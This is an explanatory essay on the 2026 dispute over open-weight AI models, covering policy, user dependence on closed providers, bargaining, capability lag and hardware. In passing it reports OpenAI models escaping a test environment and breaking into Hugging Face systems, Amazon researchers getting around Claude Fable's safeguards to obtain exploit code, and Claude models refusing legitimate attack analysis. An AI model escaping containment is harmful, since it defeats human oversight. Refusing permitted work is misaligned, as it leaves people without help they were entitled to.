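# Open-weight AI models: user independence, lost safeguards and pressure on closed providers

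## What are open-weight models, and what is the dispute about them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, whose developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Researchers have argued for years about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models. In July 2026 the argument reached the largest technology companies and the White House.

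### The letter and the reply

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, set off the dispute. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July with 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open model in the world at the time, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot sells access to K3 and has also put the full weights online for free download, as reported in The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot's own results, on the *Kimi K3* page of Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models), place it close to the strongest American models of that month. K3 was also far cheaper than those models, although British and American government testers judged its hacking skills well below theirs.

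Parts of the US government had wanted to act against Chinese open models before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published four days after the launch, describes plans from the year before. The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against the models and considered putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect have cut off American users who had no licence. Security agencies considered an official warning. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all these plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea of restrictions. According to the summary of a *New York Times* investigation in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's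 rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the president's chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce debated how far to go. The options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, also accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had copied Anthropic's model Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over it in the same week. Kratsios did not condemn the technique itself, which developers routinely use to make small, cheap models.

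Industry responded on Friday 24 July with an open letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted the absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reports more than 270 on 3 August. Microsoft has since closed the list, and Anthropic is not on it.

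The signatories first argue that open weights let universities and start-ups build on a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They say competition among developers then spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers keep control of their data and what they build without being tied to one provider. They concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as good as the attackers' and because closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the text mentions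 neither China nor Moonshot.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on Monday 27 July with a post on Anthropic's website. By then critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, were accusing the company of using safety as cover for its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argues that a ban would not address his main concerns. He worries most about an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, which could train its model in secret without ever publishing it. After that he worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry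 more risk in these areas, since it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can recall them. But he argues that a rule for American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

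The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggested. Both oppose a ban on open weights, accept that publication is irreversible, and favor targeted legal measures against illicit distillation. Amodei also grants that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, above all in biology.

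The underlying disagreement is about when evidence of harm is needed. The signatories want protections tied to harms that have already occurred, while Amodei wants the evidence before release, because nobody can act on it afterwards. A mandatory test also has little effect unless models can fail it, and an open-weight model that failed would presumably have to stay unpublished. This would not ban open-weight models as a category, but it would affect that model's developer in nearly the same way, and the signatories might well call it a premature restriction.

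Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's source of income helps to predict its position: Nvidia sells more chips the more models there are, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to list on the stock market. The prediction is loose, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter as well, though it commits its signatories to nothing. The *New York Times* describes OpenAI and Anthropic pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This need not contradict Amodei's denial, because limits on chips and distillation are restrictions too, and he openly asks for them. He also says that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

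The restrictions were not imposed. In early August the White House settled a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release but left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Reuters story published on 20 November, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reported that officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use.

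### Open weights and open source

After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a guide to the vocabulary, and its basic distinction still holds. A model is open if people can get its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them. The developer of a closed model may be its only user, or may let customers use it through a website or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. The developer also decides whether customers may alter the model, and on what terms.

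Anyone who has a model's weights can alter it without anyone's permission. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training and can change both what a model is good at and how it behaves. Users can also run the model on hardware they own or control, which is called self-hosting. Those who lack the hardware can use a third-party host, a company that runs an open-weight model it did not train and sells access to it.

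Officials and companies often call open-weight models "open-source", as the Beijing government does for K3 and Airbnb does for the Chinese models it uses. Properly used, the term requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024 (BigDATAwire, 2024). The requirements, quoted in Mitchell's *OSI AI* (2024), cover the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data themselves, and in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* the organisation defends this choice by arguing that users can combine their own private data with the training code and a description of the data that the developer cannot share.

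An open-weight release may include only the model's parameters. People who download them can run, test and fine-tune the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The developer can also use a licence to limit what people may do with the weights. CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a downloadable model whose terms did not meet the open-source criteria. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence.

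### Four degrees of dependence

What a user gains from published weights depends on who runs the model. Users who build on one closed provider are the most dependent, because the provider sets the price, the version, the rules of use and the date the service ends. Those rules can block legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face staff were investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. They turned first to Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the episode as a reason to have an alternative.

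A user with several closed providers to choose from can bargain with each by threatening to switch to another. Switching is often technically easy. Moonshot, for example, accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a customer can redirect existing software to it with few changes. But each provider alone controls its own model, so a customer who leaves a provider also loses its model. Switching also doesn't help if all the providers adopt the same rule or a government imposes one on them.

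Customers can rent an open model from a third-party host instead of the company that trained it. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States, so Alibaba, which trained the Qwen model behind Airbnb's customer-service agent, does not run the service. Several hosts can offer the same weights, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. The host still handles the requests, and it can filter them or drop the model from its catalogue. Governments can also put pressure on hosts. Washington discussed liability for hosting companies and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers.

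The least dependent users run their own copy of the weights. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, also uses Qwen, but a spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" it and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face also finished the analysis for its investigation with an open model on machines it controlled.

Having their own copy of a model's weights gives users the most choice of provider and the most control. Anyone with the hardware may serve the weights, including the user, who also decides which version to run, for how long, and with what further training and filters. The copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or is blacklisted. Users still need the hardware to run the model, and they have no claim on the next version, which the developer may keep closed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives'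 select committee on China, also holds that Chinese models remain risky even on a company's own infrastructure.

### Two theses

The case for open release rests on the exit thesis, the claim that open weights give people, firms and governments a real way to leave the few AI companies they depend on without losing what those companies provide. The thesis does not require many of them to leave. A customer who could credibly switch to an open model has a better outside option (the best result available without a deal), and a provider that wants to keep that customer has to at least match it. The thesis would be much weaker if hardly anyone could run a strong open model, if open models were too far behind closed ones to replace them, or if the developer's training choices still controlled what a user's copy does.

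The opposing thesis concerns safeguards, the measures that prevent harmful use or behaviour. A closed provider can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or withdraw a model. Each of these is a control point, a place between training and use where someone can intervene. Publishing the weights removes most of them for every copy that leaves the developer's servers. CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, noted when the letter came out that anyone can strip a downloaded model of its guardrails. According to this thesis, that loss is the main effect of open release, and it spreads to closed models. Axios expects cheap open models to reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. If customers also leave because a closed model refuses too much, as one did at Hugging Face, its developer has a commercial reason to make it refuse less. But the removed safeguards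 may have stopped few determined people, existing tools may already supply most of the danger, and closed providers may respond by cutting prices without changing their rules.

Both theses can be true because nobody can take back a published model. This protects companies that worry about what their provider will do next, but it also means that criminals can't be cut off from the model.

Owning a copy of a strong model might not stop someone from losing influence over firms, states and culture. People have this influence, called human leverage, because these need their work, money, consent or attention. According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose it step by step as AI takes over what institutions now need them for.

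## What can users refuse once they hold the weights?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He thought the possibility of exit could strengthen voice, since managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. Whether that person can realistically leave depends on their alternatives.

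Customers who hold the weights can leave a company and keep its model. How much this matters depends on whether the company might otherwise cut them off, retire or alter the model, raise the price, change the terms or read their data.

### Cut-offs

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to a few trusted partners. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

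The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, though the company had an obvious interest in making the episode look minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in American use of export controls on AI models. Fable returned with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic admits that it also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

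Customers who bought Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too, so having several sellers didn't protect them. Nobody could have remotely switched off a downloaded copy, though an order could still have made it illegal for a company to use that copy or forced American hosts to drop the model. The damage in June was probably small because customers had had Fable for only three days and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. Losing a model that a bank or hospital had built on for a year would have done much more damage.

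The other prominent case of 2026 was a business dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that offers developers models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out providing future models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

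OpenAI extended access when the cutoff deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including its most advanced model, Astra. Even after a cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX did not want to lose popular models from a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

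If those guesses are right, OpenAI backed down because it also had something to lose. But a small company that received the same notice might have had nothing to bargain with. Open weights would have let such a company keep running any model it had already downloaded, but would not have protected it against OpenAI's threat to withhold future models.

### Retired and altered models

Customers fought the retirement of GPT-4o harder than any other. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after an outcry. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work, often because the writer had built prompts and routines around its behavior, and about 27% described an emotional attachment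 to it. Lai also found that posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to invoke users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what committed users objected to than of how many people objected.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months, but in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, as Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of the model's final retirement from ChatGPT. It said its newer models had the warmth and creative range that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on free accounts who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher.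 Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, but OpenAI did not reverse itself a second time.

In Hirschman's terms, these users had voice: they could complain to the provider, and this worked once. They could switch to Gemini or Claude, but not take GPT-4o with them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some tried to build their own. With the weights, they could have run the original themselves or paid a host to run it.

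That would not clearly have been good for all of them. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. In April 2025 it had also withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. A developer cannot withdraw an update from copies on other people's machines, so users who hold the weights can refuse a repair as well as a change they dislike.

Businesses that use OpenAI's API get more warning than ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though previews may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. It set 11 December 2026 as the API shutdown date for GPT-5, sixteen months after launch. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so a customer who trained one on its own examples loses that work too. OpenAI may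 sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and stores the result can keep running it without asking the developer.

Google instead planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software would keep working, but the answers, speed and cost would change.

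Customers may find it harder to notice a change when the model keeps its name. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade responses when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski still objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Criticism worked here too, but only because people found out about the policy. The developer cannot secretly change a copy on the user's own machine, although that copy keeps any flaw the developer trained into it.

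### Prices, terms and data

A retirement can also raise the price. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and $2 per million output tokens. The replacement that OpenAI recommends costs $1 and $5, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), which uses the price list of 1 December. TecAdmin adds that a smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, costs less than GPT-5 mini did and may be good enough for simple work. Customers don't necessarily pay more after a retirement, but they have to compare models again on OpenAI's schedule.

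Nobody can raise the price of weights a user already has. The user still pays for hardware, electricity and staff, or pays a host, but hosts compete to serve the same model. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says dozens of companies sell access to open models, generally at less than a tenth of the per-token price of frontier models.

Providers change terms as well as prices. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 2027 it plans to stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs. Open-weight models come with terms too. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires products with over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. A developer can write a stricter licence for its next model, but it cannot cut off people who already have the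 files the way OpenAI could cut off Cursor. It would have to go to court to enforce a licence against them.

A self-hosted model also keeps data inside the user's own network, which Alderson considers essential for very sensitive material. Closed providers offer legally binding promises of confidentiality, and for many businesses a contract with a large company is enough, but the customer still has to trust the company to keep its promise. Someone who rents an open model from a host has to trust the host in the same way, though they can choose which host to use.

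### What a fallback is worth

An open model can help customers who never use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed service is worth v = 100 to a customer and costs the provider c = 10 to supply. If they can't agree, the customer uses a fallback that is worth d after the cost of running it. A deal creates 90 of value in total, but the customer could have had d without it, so the two sides gain v − c − d by dealing with each other. If they split that gain evenly, the provider gets its costs back plus half of the gain:

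price = c + (v − c − d)/2

| Fallback | Price | Customer's benefit after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| Poor (d = 10) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Good (d = 70) | 20 | 80 | 10 |

In all three rows the customer buys the closed service and never uses the fallback. The price still drops by half the fallback's value, so a poor fallback saves the customer 5 and a good one saves 35. The customer could reasonably spend up to 35 to keep a good fallback ready, for instance by regularly testing its software on an open model, as long as the provider knows about the fallback.

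The even split gives weak fallbacks more value than another standard model of bargaining, in which the two sides trade offers until one accepts. In that model, a threat to leave affects the price only if leaving would be better than the current offer. A customer with no fallback already gets a benefit of 45, so threatening to leave for something worth 10 isn't credible and the price stays at 55. With a fallback worth 70, the price drops to 30, just low enough to keep the customer. The two models differ on how much a good fallback saves, but in both a poor one saves little or nothing.

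Most customers pay the listed price without negotiating, so a provider will lower it only if enough of them would otherwise leave. Alderson thinks enough would. He expects that if the leading labs raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work. He borrows the idea from the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist behaves competitively if rivals could easily enter. He admits that the fit is loose, because the theory assumes that entry involves almost no sunk costs, and training a frontier model is very expensive. His argument is plausible, but he gives no data on how prices responded to particular open releases.

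He compares open models to generic drugs. When a generic is available, drug companies cut the price of the old treatment and work on developing better ones. If the closed service in the example above improves until it is worth 140 while the fallback is still worth 70, the price rises back from 20 to 40. The customer's benefit rises to 100, but the fallback restrains the provider less. Customers therefore need new open models as well as their old copies, and Alderson worries about the supply. Meta did not publish the weights of its Muse Spark models, and Alibaba has offered some of its models only through its own API.

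### The cost of switching

The cost of moving to the fallback also reduces its value. If moving costs 20, a fallback worth 70 has a net value of 50, and the even-split price rises from 20 to 30. Each unit of switching cost adds half a unit to the price, even if the customer never switches.

Moving software to a new model often takes few visible changes. TecAdmin says most code written for the retiring OpenAI models needs only a new model name and a check of a few settings. Differences in behaviour take more work to handle. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the results before they move. Some users in Lai's study said they had put substantial time into learning GPT-4o's quirks and felt that its removal had wiped out that work, even though the company was the same. Wu concludes that other models give people a real alternative only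 if they can carry over their established ways of working.

How much warning customers get also matters. Fable's users had none, Cursor had eleven weeks, and OpenAI's API customers usually have at least six months. A company is safer preparing early, because if it starts looking for hardware on the day it loses access, it has no fallback that day, however good the open models are. Open weights also have an advantage over a second closed provider, since a company running its own copy never again has to move because a provider retires the model. The first move still takes money and skilled staff, which not everyone has.

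### Those who stay

Hirschman worried about what happens to everyone else when some customers can leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had moved to trucks. The government covered the railways' losses, so neither complaints nor lost revenue forced the managers to improve.

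Something similar could happen with AI. The companies best able to run their own models are also the ones with lawyers, engineers and large contracts. Thomson Reuters, for example, runs its retrained Qwen model on its own infrastructure. If companies like it stop depending on closed providers, they have less reason to push for longer notice periods or stricter data handling, and those still pushing would mostly be individuals and small firms. Lai notes that earlier studies of online platforms found collective protest more likely when leaving is hard, which fits the GPT-4o case. If the keenest users had been able to download the model, OpenAI might have received fewer complaints and never restored it for everyone else.

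But Hirschman thought this problem arose mainly when the alternative was better and more expensive, as a private school often is. A cheaper, worse alternative attracts customers who care about price, while those who care about quality stay and complain. A rented open model is usually cheaper and less capable, so the most demanding users have reason to stay with closed providers. Self-hosting is more like the private school, because it offers more privacy and a fixed version to those who can pay for it. Open weights might therefore weaken complaints about data and model retirements, but not complaints about quality. No study has yet tested this on AI customers.

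Those who stay may also miss out on lower prices. When a provider cuts a listed price to keep customers who could leave, everyone benefits. But large customers often have individual contracts, and OpenAI says it typically uses custom ones for partners the size of SpaceX. A provider that can tell its customers apart can charge 20 to the one with a good fallback and 55 to the one without. Third-party hosts reduce this gap because small firms without their own hardware can rent a good open model as a fallback.

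## Who can run a strong open model, and how far does it trail the best?

In the bargaining example, a good fallback cut the price of the closed service by more than half, while a poor one barely changed it. An open model's value to a real customer depends on how well it does their work and whether they can run it.

### The capability lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail by capability lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match an earlier best closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day in the period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that model. The day's lag was the time since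 that date.

This test favours open models. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled versions. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with 151.6 points, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so by raw score it was at least five months behind at release. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, and OpenAI took over eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Customers would probably notice a lag closer to six months than four.

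The lag also depends on the skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

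Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models. One of the networks takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can get, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. So a lag given in months doesn't always show that there are things the open model cannot do at all.

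Other measurements of the gap range from three to eight months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The newest estimates are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

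| Source and date | What the tests cover | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many public benchmarks | Best on each day | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, with some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, with a private coding test | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
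| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Best open models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The lag depends on when it is measured. Raschka found K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and users who keep an old copy continue to fall behind after that. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that rules out Chinese models has to accept roughly twice the lag.

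Public benchmarks tend to understate how far open models trail the best closed ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, whose tests included some that developers could not have trained on, put it about eight months behind. GLM-5.2 nearly matched the leading closed models on public mathematics problems, scoring 98.6% on one set against 100% for GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages it scored 42% against 78%. Contributors to the forum LessWrong compared the two kinds of test in *how far behind are open models* and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suggests this is because open developers may tune their models harder for the public tests. But the private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often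 use third-party hosts, some of which may serve degraded versions.

It is just as uncertain whether the lag is shrinking. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, half-jokingly extended the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index to zero and got a date of 3 December 2026. But when he repeated this on 18 separate benchmarks, he found the average lag flat at just under five months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that a gap remained on the main index in late November, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and K3.1 Pro at 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that hurt Chinese models. The article forecasts that tighter controls on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

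However, a customer may not need the newest model. Users of the comparison site Arena preferred K3's front-end coding to that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), even though K3 was far behind on hacking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic its money. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk thinks open models became good enough for practical work in April 2026, or July at the latest, judged against the generation of closed models released in November 2025. If RedMonk is right, customers whose work those closed models could handle now have a fallback, and a six-month lag matters little to them. Customers who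 compete on having the best model, such as security firms, don't have that fallback.

### The hardware

A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Moonshot publishes K3 in a 4-bit format and, according to Nvidia, trained it to work at that precision from the fine-tuning stage onwards. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A high-end gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes, so storing the weights would take 59 of them. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes, and companies usually buy these in servers of eight, which hold 1.13 terabytes. The weights alone do not fit in one such server, and K3 also needs memory for the text it is processing.

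In nearly all its layers, K3 picks 16 of 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, for each token, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time, according to Hugging Face. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts. Keeping the model on a disk and loading experts as needed is possible in principle, but slow. At 4 bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second. Each token could therefore take up to about seven seconds, and a 500-token answer up to about an hour.

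Stronger compression lets K3 fit on a single server with eight H200s. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, from the volunteer group QuantTrio, stores the model's experts at 2.5 bits per weight, which brings the total to about 0.9 terabytes. This version has a shorter maximum input, about 700,000 tokens instead of a million, and is probably somewhat less accurate, since Moonshot trained the model for 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 24 GB cards | 141 GB chips |
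|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 23 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 59 | 10 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. A household could realistically run only the first model in the table, which fits on a single gaming card or a laptop with plenty of memory and leaves some memory free to work in. Tom's Hardware reports that it scores 20 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as Inkling 2 Mini, a new American model of the same class. That is less than half of K3.1 Pro's score and less than a third of Fable 5.2's.

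It is harder to say how many months these models trail the best. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that still held in late 2026, a single card would run a model roughly as good as the best closed model of late 2025. The index scores suggest a wider gap, but the index keeps adding harder tests, which makes small models look worse, and Epoch's estimate relied on older benchmarks. A small model may be adequate for summarising documents or sorting email and still fail at a long programming task.

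### Renting or owning

K3 is too big for nearly everyone's own machines, so most people who use it rent it, which is also usually cheaper than running a copy. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the advertised price of its developer, Z.ai, and about $85 with Opus 4.6. A company that wanted its own copy of GLM-5.2 might rent an eight-chip server at $3 per chip per hour, an invented but plausible price. The server would cost about $17,500 a month whether it was busy or idle. The same money would buy about 380 of AISI's runs from Z.ai, or 38 billion tokens. A company that used fewer tokens than that a month would pay more for its own copy, even before paying anyone to maintain it. A host can keep the same server busy by sharing it among many customers.

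Organizations usually run their own copy of an open model to control their data and the model version. Large companies with confidential material may well find this worth the money. For most others, the practical alternative to OpenAI or Anthropic is a third-party host that runs open models.

### Who uses open models

*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduced a study by Nagle and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech that used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. According to MIT Sloan, closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens, although open models cost 87% less to run, reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and soon narrowed the gap further. Nagle and Yue found cases where customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks.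 They estimate that switching in these cases would have cut average prices by over 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimate that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

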